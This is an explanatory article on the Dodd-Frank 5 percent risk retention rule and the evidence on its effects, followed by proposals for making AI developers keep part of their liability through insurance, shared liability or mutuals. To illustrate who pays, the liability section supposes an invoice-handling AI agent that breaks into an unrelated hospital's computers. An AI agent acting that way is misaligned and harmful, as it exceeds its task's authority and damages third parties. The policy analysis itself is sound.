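# The Dodd-Frank risk retention rule as a model for AI developer liability

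## What does the 5 percent rule require, and what was it meant to fix?

The United States credit risk retention rule requires a firm that packages loans into securities to keep at least 5 percent of the risk that the borrowers will not repay. Congress ordered the rule in section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010, its main legislative response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and six federal agencies jointly issued it in 2014. The rule is based on the idea, often called "skin in the game", that people take more care over a loan if they will bear some of the loss.

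Some writers on AI liability now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. A company that trains an AI model often releases it or sells access to it, and other businesses then use it. These writers think the company that built the model should keep part of the liability if harm follows. How much the financial rule supports their case depends on its details, which are more specific than the slogan suggests.

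### From borrower to investor

Suppose a family borrows $300,000 from a local lender to buy a house. If the lender keeps the loan, it collects the payments for thirty years, and if the family stops paying and the house sells for less than the debt, the lender takes the loss. The lender therefore has good reason to check the family's payslips and get an honest valuation of the house.

In a securitization, the lender instead sells the loan, perhaps within weeks, to a second firm called the sponsor. The sponsor buys about 330 such loans, worth about $100 million in total, and transfers the pool to a trust, a legal shell that exists only to hold it. The trust sells securities to investors such as pension funds and insurers, and the family's monthly payments pass through the trust to them. The securities usually come in several classes. Holders of the senior class are paid first, while holders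 of the lowest class absorb the first losses in exchange for a higher return. The investors' cash passes through the trust and the sponsor to the lender, who can lend it again.

Securitization can lower the cost of credit, and it lets a lender whose customers all live in one region avoid carrying all of that region's risk. The agencies pointed out both benefits in the notice that accompanied the final rule, the Federal Register's *Credit Risk Retention* (2014), and they wanted to repair the market rather than close it.

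A lender that sells its loans has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay than one that keeps them. Suppose a lender earns a $3,000 fee on each loan, and a careful check of a family's income costs $500. If the check shows that the family cannot afford the house, a lender that keeps its loans has spent $500 to avoid a loss that could reach $100,000, while a lender that sells them has spent $500 and lost the $3,000 fee. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The sponsor may be just as prone to it, since it also makes its money when the securities sell.

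Investors could discipline careless lenders by paying less for their loans, but only if they could tell which lenders were careless. The seller has the loan files and knows which applications were rushed, while the buyer has only a summary. A seller who can tell good loans from bad can also keep the good ones and sell the rest. Investors who suspect this will pay less for every pool, so careful lenders get no better price than careless ones.

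The agencies concluded that, before the crisis, investors lacked information that sponsors and lenders had, and some firms repackaged securities into further securities whose value was even harder to judge. They also concluded that some lenders loosened their standards because they believed they could pass the loans on and keep little or no exposure. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling* (2018), reported that several observers considered this "originate-to-distribute" model "a root cause" of the crisis. It also quoted one of the Act's co-authors, who had called risk retention "the single most important part" of the law.

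### Who keeps the risk, and in what form

Section 941 added section 15G to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The new section, published in the U.S. Code as *Credit risk retention*, requires regulators to make any "securitizer" keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk of the assets it transfers to others through asset-backed securities, and to forbid it to hedge that risk. A securitizer is either the issuer of the securities or a person who "organizes and initiates" the deal by selling or transferring assets to the issuer. Congress gave the agencies 270 days to write the rule, but they took more than four years, releasing a first proposal in April 2011, a heavily revised one in September 2013 and a final rule in December 2014. Sponsors of these securities had to comply from December 2015 for those backed by home loans and from December 2016 for all others.

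The final rule puts the duty on the sponsor, so the lender that made the loan may keep none of the risk. In theory, a sponsor with its own money at stake will be choosier about the loans it buys, and lenders will have to adjust. Under *Credit Risk Retention* (2014), the rule's text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a sponsor can pass part of the duty back to a lender if the lender agrees to buy the interest. The lender must take at least a fifth of the total requirement, but no more than its own share of the loans in the pool. A lender that supplied less than a fifth of the pool therefore cannot take part.

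Sponsors may choose between two basic forms of retention. With a proportional share, which the rule calls a vertical interest, the sponsor keeps at least 5 percent of every class of securities, from the safest to the riskiest, and so bears a fixed percentage of every dollar of loss. With a first-loss share, or horizontal interest, the sponsor keeps the bottom slice of the deal, which absorbs all losses up to a limit and none beyond it. That slice must be worth at least 5 percent of the fair value of all the securities in the deal. A sponsor can also mix the two, say 2 percent of one and 3 percent of the other, as long as the percentages add up to at least 5, or put cash in a reserve account in place of the first-loss share. For an ordinary pool, the sponsor measures its share once, on the day the deal closes.

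The two forms behave very differently when borrowers default, although they look equivalent on paper. For example, if all the securities in a $100 million pool sell at par (face value), a 5 percent first-loss share has a face value of $5 million.

| Losses on the pool | Sponsor's loss with a 5 percent proportional share | Sponsor's loss with a $5 million first-loss share |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $0.15 million | $3 million |
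| $8 million | $0.4 million | $5 million |

At the lower level of losses, the first-loss share costs the sponsor twenty times as much as the proportional share. But the cost of the next dollar of loss affects the sponsor's behaviour more than the total cost does. With a proportional share, each further dollar of loss costs the sponsor five cents, however large the losses already are. With a first-loss share, it costs the sponsor a full dollar until losses reach $5 million, and nothing after that.

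Now suppose the sponsor could run an extra round of income checks that would cost $200,000 and prevent $1 million of losses. The checks are clearly worthwhile for everyone combined. A sponsor with a proportional share would save only $50,000, so it would not run them. A sponsor with a first-loss share that expects losses of $4 million would save the whole $1 million, so it would. But if that sponsor expects losses of $8 million, the checks would reduce them only to $7 million, which would still wipe out its share, so it has no more reason to pay for them than if it had kept nothing.

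The first-loss share can also reward gambling. A pool that is certain to lose $5 million has the same average loss as one with an even chance of losing nothing or $10 million. A sponsor with a proportional 5 percent share would expect to lose $0.25 million on either. A sponsor that bears the first $5 million of losses would lose all $5 million on the certain pool but only $2.5 million on average on the risky one, because investors would bear the other $5 million if the risky pool lost $10 million.

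Measuring the retained slice at fair value makes it harder for a sponsor to satisfy the rule with a slice that everybody expects to disappear. The bottom slice of a deal often sells below face value, because buyers expect defaults to reduce its payments. If buyers value that slice at half its face amount in a $100 million deal, and everything else sells at par, the sponsor has to hold about $9.5 million of face value to reach the required 5 percent. The agencies dropped fair-value measurement for the proportional share, where a sponsor that holds 5 percent of each class holds 5 percent of the deal's value whatever the classes are worth.

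### How the rule stops sponsors from shedding the risk

The sponsor could otherwise avoid the risk of its 5 percent share by selling or insuring it. The rule therefore bars the sponsor from selling the share to anyone except an affiliate in which it has a majority stake, which is bound by the same restriction. Neither the sponsor nor its affiliates may reduce the sponsor's exposure through a contract that pays out when those particular securities or loans go bad.

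The rule also restricts borrowing against the share. Under the eCFR text, the sponsor may pledge its share as security for a loan only if it stays liable for the whole debt. Without that condition, a sponsor could borrow $4.5 million from a bank against its $5 million share and, if the share lost its value, hand it over instead of repaying the loan. Most of the risk would then belong to the bank.

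The rule allows some hedges. A sponsor may protect itself against changes in interest rates or currencies, which have nothing to do with how well anyone checked the borrowers. It may also hedge using a broad index of securities, as long as no class from the deal makes up more than 10 percent of the index and all the sponsor's own deals together make up no more than 20 percent. These exceptions let a sponsor insure against a bad year for the whole market while staying exposed to its own bad choices.

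The restrictions also expire. For most loans, they end when borrowers have paid the pool down to 33 percent of its starting balance, when the securities have shrunk to 33 percent of theirs, or two years after closing, whichever comes last. For pools made up entirely of home loans, they last at least five years and until the balance has fallen to 25 percent, but no more than seven years. A time limit makes sense because bad loans tend to fail early, and a default in year twelve probably has more to do with a lost job than with careless lending. But it also lets a sponsor sell its share of a pool of thirty-year mortgages with most of the pool's scheduled life remaining.

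### Where the rule does not reach

The largest gap in the rule is for home loans, the loans that had gone wrong. Congress exempted any pool made up entirely of "qualified residential mortgages" and left the regulators to define the term. Their definition could be "no broader than" that of a "qualified mortgage", a category in consumer lending law for loans that meet standards meant to show that the borrower can repay. The regulators chose the broadest definition allowed, making the two identical. The exemption also follows later amendments to the lending standard, so loosening that standard would widen the gap without any change to the retention rule.

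To be exempt from retaining any of the risk, a sponsor must pool only loans that qualify, and none may be thirty days or more behind on payments when the pool is put together. The firm that transfers the loans to the trust must also certify that its internal controls can catch loans that do not qualify. If one is later found in the pool, the sponsor can keep the exemption by buying the loan back at its full unpaid balance within 90 days of the discovery.

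Barney Frank, the Massachusetts congressman for whom the Act is partly named, told The New York Times in October 2014 that the exception had consumed the rule and that home loans now had no risk retention at all. The regulators had started out closer to his position. Their 2011 proposal would have reserved the exemption for loans with a down payment of at least 20 percent, and in 2013 they invited comment on an alternative requiring 30 percent. They dropped both, mainly because they feared that a large down payment would shut out families who could afford the monthly payments but had little saved. They also thought that a second definition of a safe mortgage would add costs for lenders who already faced legal liability if they ignored a borrower's ability to repay. In the Federal Register notice, they committed to reviewing the definition periodically.

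The regulators' answer is a reasonable defence of the exemption as housing policy, but it does not really address Frank's complaint that Congress had chosen an incentive and the agencies had replaced it with a checklist. A sponsor with money at stake has a reason to look for faults that the checklist's drafters did not think of.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders and turn them into securities. Congress stated that they do not count as federal agencies, which kept them out of the exemption for loans that the government itself insures or guarantees. However, they guarantee investors full and timely payment, and regulators wrote the rule to accept that guarantee as retention while the companies are in federal conservatorship or receivership with capital support from the United States. In one sense this is far more than 5 percent,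 because the guarantor bears all of the credit risk. But taxpayers bear part of that risk, and the ban on hedging does not apply.

The statute also allows retention below 5 percent for commercial mortgages, business loans and car loans that meet underwriting standards set by the banking regulators. In commercial mortgage deals, an outside investor may hold the first-loss share in the sponsor's place. The statute calls for this investor to have examined every loan in the pool and to have the money to cover losses. After five years, the investor may sell the share to another investor who meets the same tests. This option reflects a different view of who should bear the risk, placing it on an expert buyer with its own capital instead of on the seller.

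The D.C. Circuit opened the remaining large gap in the rule in 2018. A collateralized loan obligation (CLO) is a fund that holds pieces of large loans, typically 100 to 250 of them, to companies already deep in debt. It raises its money by selling securities in classes. In an "open-market" CLO, the manager first agrees terms with investors, and the fund then uses their money to buy loans from unrelated sellers. The agencies treated the manager as the sponsor and required it to hold 5 percent. The managers' trade association sued and won in *Loan Syndications and Trading Association v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

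The court reasoned from the statute's wording that only someone who has held an asset can "transfer" it, and only someone who has held a risk can "retain" part of it. A CLO manager gives instructions and collects fees but never owns the loans, so the agencies were in effect ordering it to buy a risk it had never had. The judges thought this changed the meaning of "retain" to "obtain". They also noted the agencies' own estimate that managers with poor access to capital might leave the business and CLO fundraising could fall by 37 percent.

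The agencies warned that any bank could avoid the rule by hiring an outside manager to "select" loans the bank had approved in advance, so that nobody in the deal would count as a securitizer. The court answered that such a bank would still be transferring its own loans indirectly, so the rule would still apply. The judges saw little risk if other deals did come to resemble open-market CLOs, since the managers' pay already depends on how the loans perform. They added that no more than six CLOs had defaulted in the crisis, compared with 435 of the funds that had repackaged other asset-backed securities. Without the total number of each, these counts support the judges' point only weakly.

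The decision was unanimous, and the agencies did not ask the full court to rehear the case, as the law firm Milbank noted. The ruling exempted a market of roughly $500 billion from the rule, by the Congressional Research Service's estimate. It did not cover CLOs that lenders create to move their own loans off their books, because those lenders have something to retain.

Regulators have not changed the 5 percent requirement since. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed removing an option that let the bank arranging a corporate loan hold the 5 percent in place of the CLO manager (*Streamlining Regulations Concerning Public Welfare Investments, Open Market Collateralized Loan Obligations*, 2026). The OCC considers the option irrelevant now that managers don't have to hold anything. The OCC (2026) list of the year's final rules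 did not include the removal as of its 1 September entry. In September 2025 the SEC (2025) asked for comment on whether to change the definition of "asset-backed security" in its disclosure rules. The retention rule takes its definition from the Securities Exchange Act, so changing the disclosure definition would not by itself alter who must keep the 5 percent.

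## Did keeping a share of the risk lead to better loans?

Forcing sponsors to keep some of the risk could make loans safer in several ways. Sponsors and lenders might check borrowers more carefully, as Congress hoped. They might also lend less against each property and charge more for the loan, which would reduce losses even if no one learned more about the borrowers. And investors might learn something about a pool of loans from what its sponsor chooses to keep. Most studies of retention measure some mixture of these effects, but only the first directly supports the idea that people take more care when their own money is at stake.

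### Did selling loans make lenders careless?

A fair test needs borrowers who are nearly identical but whose loans are not equally easy to sell. Showing that loans defaulted more often when lenders sold them isn't enough, because investors may have sensibly taken the riskier ones. Investors who own small pieces of thousands of loans can absorb a default more easily than a local bank.

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) bases such a test on the FICO score, the standard American measure of how likely a borrower is to miss payments. Guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had made 620 a common cutoff, and private investors followed it. A lender could therefore sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 than if the borrower scored 619. Because the lender was more likely to have to keep the loan to the borrower with 619, it had more reason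 to ask about things the score does not measure, such as how secure the borrower's job was.

The sample covered more than a million securitized home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans to borrowers who had given no proof of income, more than twice as many were just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Those just above 620 were more likely to default within two years, by about 1 percentage point against an average of 5 percent, although they should have been slightly safer. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), summarising the later journal version, put the gap at between half a point and 1 point. Borrowers who had documented their income faced a similar cutoff at 600, but default rates on either side of it did not differ significantly. That fits the theory, because a diligent lender has less to discover about a borrower with full paperwork.

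Bubb and Kaufman (2009), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argued that lenders could have produced the same pattern without selling any loans. Suppose a closer check costs $500 and catches half of the applicants who would default, and each default costs the lender $20,000. The check pays for itself only if the applicant's chance of default is above 5 percent. If applicants with a score of 620 have that chance of default, a sensible lender checks only those below 620. The checks weed out half the future defaulters just below 620, so about 2.6 percent of the loans made there go bad, compared with 5 percent just above it.

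The two explanations differ on whether the share of loans that lenders sell also has to jump at 620. Keys and colleagues had data only on securitized loans, so a jump in the number of those loans could simply mean that lenders were approving more applicants. Bubb and Kaufman could calculate the share. They found that in the market dominated by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, defaults jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold did not. For loans too large for those two companies to buy, the share was lower just below 620. Bubb and Kaufman inferred that private buyers had seen the danger and deliberately left more of the loans just below 620 with the lenders.

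Some of the original evidence is hard to reconcile with this account. New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 that sharply reduced securitization of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit), then repealed them. Keys and colleagues found that the gap in defaults at 620 quickly returned after the repeal, which one would not expect if it came only from lenders' own checking costs. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) then added loans that banks had kept to the analysis, and still found an effect on screening in subprime loans with little documentation. The case that selling loans made lenders careless is therefore fairly good for that part of the market, but much weaker for mortgages in general.

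### Stakes that firms chose to keep

Before the rule, some sponsors made the loans in their pools themselves and others bought them from unrelated lenders. Demiroglu and James (2009), in *Works of Friction?*, compared the two in 526 deals from 2003 to 2007 backed by "Alt-A" mortgages, which often had limited documentation. Sponsors frequently held the lowest class of securities, so a lender that was also the sponsor bore more of the losses on its own loans. By August 2009, pools whose only lender was also the sponsor had lost 2.1 percent of their original balance on average, while pools from unrelated lenders had lost 4.4 percent.

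Part of that gap arose because the unrelated lenders' loans looked riskier from the start. A significant difference remained after Demiroglu and James allowed for credit scores, loan sizes relative to house values, later changes in house prices and other factors, and it was largest where more of the loans lacked documentation. But the firms had chosen these arrangements themselves. A lender that sponsored some pools and sold to others may have kept its better loans for its own pools. If so, the loss figures partly reflect that sorting and are weaker evidence of how carefully anyone checked the loans.

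Investors also seem to have recognized that pools from unrelated lenders were riskier. They demanded higher yields on them, and those deals needed a larger share of lower classes to absorb losses before their senior securities could get the top credit rating. This weakens the argument for a compulsory share, since a sponsor that can get a better price by keeping some risk already has a reason to keep it. The argument still has some force, because investors can demand higher yields on riskier pools without demanding enough to cover the added risk.

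Investors also can't price in a transfer of risk that they don't know about. In commercial mortgage deals, a specialist investor usually bought the bottom slice, known as the B-piece, and other investors relied on that buyer to inspect the loans. *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?* (Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani, 2019) found that these buyers could pass their exposure on to collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), funds that repackaged existing securities, without the rest of the market knowing. When they did, the more senior securities in the original deal became more likely to default. The whole effect came from slices sold to CDOs within the first twelve months.

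Together, these studies support the rule's ban on selling and hedging more strongly than its 5 percent minimum. Investors could reward a stake they could see, but they couldn't protect themselves when it was sold or hedged without their knowledge.

### What changed when the rule took effect

Because the exemptions cover so much of the home-loan market, the clearest evidence on the rule comes from commercial mortgages. Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, studied 62,155 of these loans, in deals that closed between January 2014 and March 2018. About 12,800 were in deals that the rule covered from December 2016. The rest carried guarantees from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, so the rule changed little for them. Furfine measured how much the covered loans changed after that date and subtracted the change in the guaranteed loans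 over the same period, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out.

On this measure, interest rates on covered loans rose by 0.47 percentage points, which adds $47,000 a year in interest on a $10 million loan. The amount lent fell by 3.6 percent of the property's value, or $360,000 on a $10 million building. Property income also rose relative to loan payments, by about 26 cents for every dollar due.

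These loans were safer, but that doesn't show that anyone was checking borrowers more carefully, because a lender can cut the size of a loan without learning anything new about the building or its owner. Safer loans would also normally carry lower rates, so the increase in rates suggests that sponsors passed the cost of holding their 5 percent on to borrowers. There is also evidence that lending fell. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed the later research, reported that compulsory retention reduced the volume of new commercial mortgage securities.

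To look for signs of more careful checking, Furfine compared loans with the same interest rate, loan-to-value ratio and income cover to see which had run into trouble by June 2018. Covered loans were 4.8 percentage points less likely to have a status other than "performing". This finding is the closest to what Congress wanted, but Furfine called it preliminary. Only 4.6 percent of loans in the sample had such a status, and about four-fifths of those were on a watchlist but still up to date with payments. In the journal version, Furfine (2020) still claimed only that covered loans "appear to be less likely" to become troubled.

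The comparison group, loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also causes some difficulty. Lending standards for these loans loosened during the same period, and the method counts that loosening as part of the rule's effect. Almost all of them were for apartment buildings, while those covered by the rule included loans for offices and shops, although Furfine found similar results for apartment buildings alone. The interest-rate estimate is also sensitive to adjustments. It was only 0.15 points before Furfine accounted for market conditions, loan type, lender and uncertainty about when each loan would be securitized.

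One detail does point towards incentives. Among loans on apartment buildings, lenders lent less against a property only when they were also the sponsor of the deal, and so directly subject to the rule. The rule's design assumes that the pressure will pass down to independent lenders, but for that measure and that type of building it did not. In the full sample, though, independent lenders tightened their terms too.

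The greater safety of home loans since the crisis is poor evidence that risk retention works, because so much else changed. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Bratton and Levitin, 2019) argued that new underwriting and documentation standards, which bind every mortgage lender, effectively prevent a return to large-scale subprime lending, and that prosecutions after the crisis reinforced those standards. It also found that banks had left the riskier end of the market and more lightly regulated lenders had moved in, so a study of banks alone would overstate how well the reforms worked.

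### What investors can learn from the form of the share

If sponsors can choose how much to keep, investors can take a large stake as a sign that the sponsor expects few losses. The rule largely removed that signal. In *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation*, Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2019) collected 206 commercial mortgage deals from 2017 and 2018. In every deal for which they could find the figures, the issuer had kept exactly the legal minimum. In Furfine's data, the bottom slice averaged 3.4 percent of a deal's face value before the crisis and was larger in riskier pools. Afterwards it was almost always between 10.0 and 10.6 percent of face value, which was worth about 5 percent of the deal at market prices.

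Sponsors can still choose the form of the share, and investors can learn something about the loans from that choice. Suppose one $100 million pool will lose $1 million and another will lose $4 million. With a 5 percent proportional share, the worse pool costs its sponsor only $150,000 more than the better one. With a first-loss share, it costs $3 million more. A sponsor that knows its loans are bad will therefore try to avoid the first-loss form, so investors can take another sponsor's acceptance of it as a sign of better loans.

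Prices are consistent with this. The securities paid an average of about 1.3 percentage points above benchmark rates, and Flynn and colleagues found that those from first-loss deals paid 0.07 to 0.10 points less than those from other deals. For securities rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, the difference was between 0.6 and 1 point. A BBB security takes losses in the same order no matter who owns the slice beneath it, so a lower yield suggests that investors expected better loans.

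However, the sponsors of these first-loss deals in practice always sold the bottom slice to an outside B-piece buyer, as the rule allows for commercial mortgages. That buyer can demand the removal of bad loans before the deal closes, so investors may be paying for a second inspection as well as for a signal. Sponsors may also have had little left to signal. Flynn, Ghent and colleagues (2020) concluded in the published version of the study, *Informational Efficiency in Securitization after Dodd-Frank*, that sponsors in this market now know little that investors don't.

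### What a larger stake does after the deal closes

After selling loans, a sponsor often still influences what happens when a borrower stops paying. *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* compared similar loans that the same lender securitized at the same time, some in deals with retention and some without, and found strong evidence that retention reduced moral hazard.

Broxterman and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern in commercial real estate CLOs, which hold short-term loans on buildings that the owners are renovating or trying to fill with tenants. The sponsors make the loans themselves, unlike the open-market CLO managers that the D.C. Circuit released from the rule in 2018. These sponsors keep about 18 percent of each deal on average, far more than 5 percent, and their share includes all of the lowest classes.

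These deals contain tests that protect the senior investors. If the loans lose too much value, the trust stops paying the lowest classes and uses the cash to repay the senior ones. A sponsor that owns the lowest classes therefore has a strong reason to put off revaluing a troubled building. The sponsor may also buy a bad loan out of the pool at full price. If a $20 million loan is worth $14 million, the trust gets its $20 million and the sponsor takes a $6 million loss outside the deal.

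Broxterman and colleagues found that sponsors who also controlled the firms managing the loans changed loan terms and bought out distressed loans more often, and that fewer of their loans defaulted. This is good for investors as long as the sponsor can afford it, but the researchers worried that a long downturn could exhaust sponsors' ability to do it and bring the postponed losses back all at once. In these deals, keeping a share of the risk gave sponsors a reason to protect their own stake, which protected investors only up to a point.

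The 2018 ruling should provide another test, since managers of open-market CLOs had been subject to the rule for little more than a year. Morgan Stanley's analysts added $10 billion to their forecast of new CLOs that year and warned that credit quality could suffer, according to GlobalCapital's *CLO credit quality could weaken without risk retention, says Morgan Stanley*. But the warning was a prediction, and the analysts based it on a shortage of loans to buy.

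### When the people holding the risk misjudge it

The financial crisis is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that retention prevents bad lending. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept all of the credit risk on the securities they guaranteed and still did badly. Furfine cites the economist Paul Willen's argument that financial firms were already too exposed to property before the crisis, so a rule that made them hold more would have been a mistake.

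A bank with a stake in a pool of loans has a reason to look for risks, but only the ones it thinks might be there. If it expects the pool to lose $200,000, it won't spend $500,000 to prevent that loss, even if it would bear all of it. If the pool then loses $20 million, the stake has put the loss on the bank without preventing it. Many lenders and investors made this kind of error before 2007, when they assumed that house prices would keep rising and that even risky borrowers would be able to refinance.

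The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz made a broader version of this criticism in *Protecting Investors in Securitization Transactions* (2012). He accepted that Dodd-Frank had addressed one alleged flaw in securitization, but questioned how much that flaw had contributed to the crisis. He asked why, if selling loans makes lenders careless, standards had not fallen in the same way for other kinds of securitized loans. He also saw a danger in requiring firms to keep a share of the risk, because some evidence suggested that investors had bought senior securities on the strength of the arranging banks keeping the riskiest slices, and both turned out to be wrong about the risk.

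Schwarcz thought the Act had done little about excessive faith in mathematical models, or about investors' willingness to follow the crowd into securities they didn't understand. He also pointed to conflicts of interest inside firms. Some firms rewarded managers for earning profits at low measured risk, so the managers bought products that paid small, steady gains but very rarely produced enormous losses. Requiring a firm to keep 5 percent of the risk doesn't change those managers' bonuses, or the pay of an employee who earns a commission on every loan. Schwarcz wanted financial firms to tie pay to long-term performance, including the pay of managers below the top level.

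## Which proposals would make AI developers keep part of the liability?

A sponsor that sells a loan passes on the risk unless a law makes it keep some. An AI developer that sells access to a model starts out more exposed, because people harmed by the model may still be able to sue the developer. Its incentive to take care then depends on how much of the cost of those lawsuits it can shift to others.

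### Who pays when a model causes harm?

Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a software company, the deployer, which uses it to build an agent that handles invoices. A wholesaler subscribes to the agent. While trying to collect a payment, the agent breaks into the computers of a hospital that has never dealt with any of these companies, and causes $50 million of damage.

The hospital could try to sue all three companies, but it isn't clear which would have to pay. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who is responsible for a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. The policy researcher Dean Ball expects claimants to pursue whoever has the most money. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) gave the example of Manus, an agent that a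 Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. Ball thought that if Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

Suppose a court orders the developer to pay the full $50 million. Its contract with the deployer may include an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the developer for such claims. The indemnity can't stop the hospital from suing, since the hospital never signed it, but it affects who ultimately pays. If the deployer has only $5 million, the developer recovers that much and must cover the other $45 million. If the developer's insurer covers $20 million of that, the developer's residual liability is $25 million. If the developer has only $10 million of its own, the hospital goes without the remaining $15 million.

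Developers can also indemnify their customers. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, described how Microsoft promised in late 2023 to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months. Large customers can therefore push some liability back to the developer. But the hospital isn't a customer, so it lacks that bargaining power.

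Developers probably insure most of their smaller liabilities already. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reported that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of harm AI has caused so far, although insurers are adding more exclusions for AI. Disasters are less well insured, because policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit what the insurer pays on any one claim.

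No published proposal seems to apply the 5 percent rule itself to AI. The proposals with the most similar reasoning borrow from car insurance, the funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails, and nuclear power.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Several American proposals would have the government license private organizations to verify whether AI developers meet safety goals. The developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compared these verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Securities issuers could shop around for a good rating, so the agencies were under pressure to be lenient. Weil, a law professor, expects AI verifiers to face the same pressure.

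Supporters of private verifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for more than a century and charges manufacturers for it. Weil replied that fire insurers, who would have had to pay for the laboratory's mistakes, backed it in its early decades. Charging manufacturers works now because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could burn, so they want it tested properly. An AI agent, however, can harm third parties that never bought anything from its developer, such as the hospital above.

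Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, but insurers would judge each developer's safety. An insurer would assess the developer's models, set a premium and require the developer to fix problems to keep its cover. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A major new training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), would trigger a new assessment.

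Weil would still have the developer bear some of the cost but does not specify a percentage or a form. The developer's share could be a first-loss share, such as the first $50 million of any claim, or a proportional one, such as 5 percent of every claim. The developer would also be liable for anything above the policy limit, until its assets ran out.

An insured developer's incentive to invest in safety depends on whether the insurer can verify the improvement. Suppose a $2 million containment system would cut a developer's expected claims by $10 million. If the insurer can verify this, it can lower the premium by nearly $10 million, so the developer will buy the system even if it keeps none of the liability. If the insurer can't tell whether the system works, the premium stays the same, and a developer that keeps 5 percent of the liability won't spend $2 million to save $500,000.

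Weil's plan is in one respect the reverse of the 5 percent rule, which forbids a sponsor to insure its share. The insurer in Weil's plan more closely resembles the outside investor in commercial mortgage deals, who protects others only if that investor keeps the risk. Weil wants insurers to have enough capital to cover the losses they insure, but does not set a minimum share of the risk that they must keep.

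Weil also concedes that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer can't lose more than its capital, so it has little more reason than a paid auditor to be careful about a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. For those risks, Weil would add public oversight and make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses, when the developer can still pay.

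### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposed that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money to pay for the losses, the other frontier developers would together cover the rest. Friedman took the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the claims of a member that has failed.

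For example, suppose an AI system causes $100 billion of damage and the responsible developer can pay only $30 billion. The other developers owe the remaining $70 billion, divided according to how risky each one is. Three developers with risk weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent would pay $35 billion, $21 billion and $14 billion. The responsible developer therefore bears the first losses, and the others each bear a proportional share of the rest.

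This gives the responsible developer no new reason to take care, since it can lose only what it has, as under ordinary liability. The new pressure would come from its rivals, which Friedman expects to monitor each other, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. At present, a company that pays for such tools bears the whole cost, while its competitors can often copy them.

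Friedman suggested basing the formula for dividing the bill on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly reflect how big a developer is. A developer that doubled its spending on safety but stayed the same size would owe the same share, so the formula would reward precautions only if it also measured them.

Friedman also doubted that a developer should always have to go bankrupt before the others pay. A failing company might be close to an important safety advance, or a less careful competitor might buy its technology. The law could instead set a fixed dollar amount at which the others start paying, and treat their payments as loans. That would keep the company running, but the company would have less reason to avoid the loss unless it really had to repay the loans.

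Friedman expects developers to respond by forming a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist proposed one in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. All three have a commercial interest in the idea because they have worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance.

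Trout's 2025 paper had already described how a law could lead developers to form such a mutual. The law would require only the few leading developers to buy cover, and only for specified catastrophes, but each would need about $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Trout expects few or no offers much above $500 million, which would leave developers to form a mutual. If they failed to agree on one, the government could force insurers to pool the risk at a higher price.

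A mutual insurer would spread each developer's losses across all its members. Suppose five developers own one equally, and it covers a $2 billion loss caused by one of them. Each owner in effect loses $400 million. For every extra dollar of damage, the developer that caused it bears 20 cents instead of the full dollar, and each of the other four bears 20 cents instead of nothing. Because this weakens a developer's incentive to avoid causing damage, the mutual would have to charge careless members more or make them pay the first part of any claim.

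Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive would make a developer bear its own risk by keeping all of it inside the company, but Trout is concerned that the company may misjudge that risk. Overconfident founders racing for market share would be just as overconfident when setting their own premium, whereas an outside insurer might not be. Lenders before 2007 kept risks they didn't understand, which gives Trout's concern some support.

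### A nuclear model for catastrophic harm

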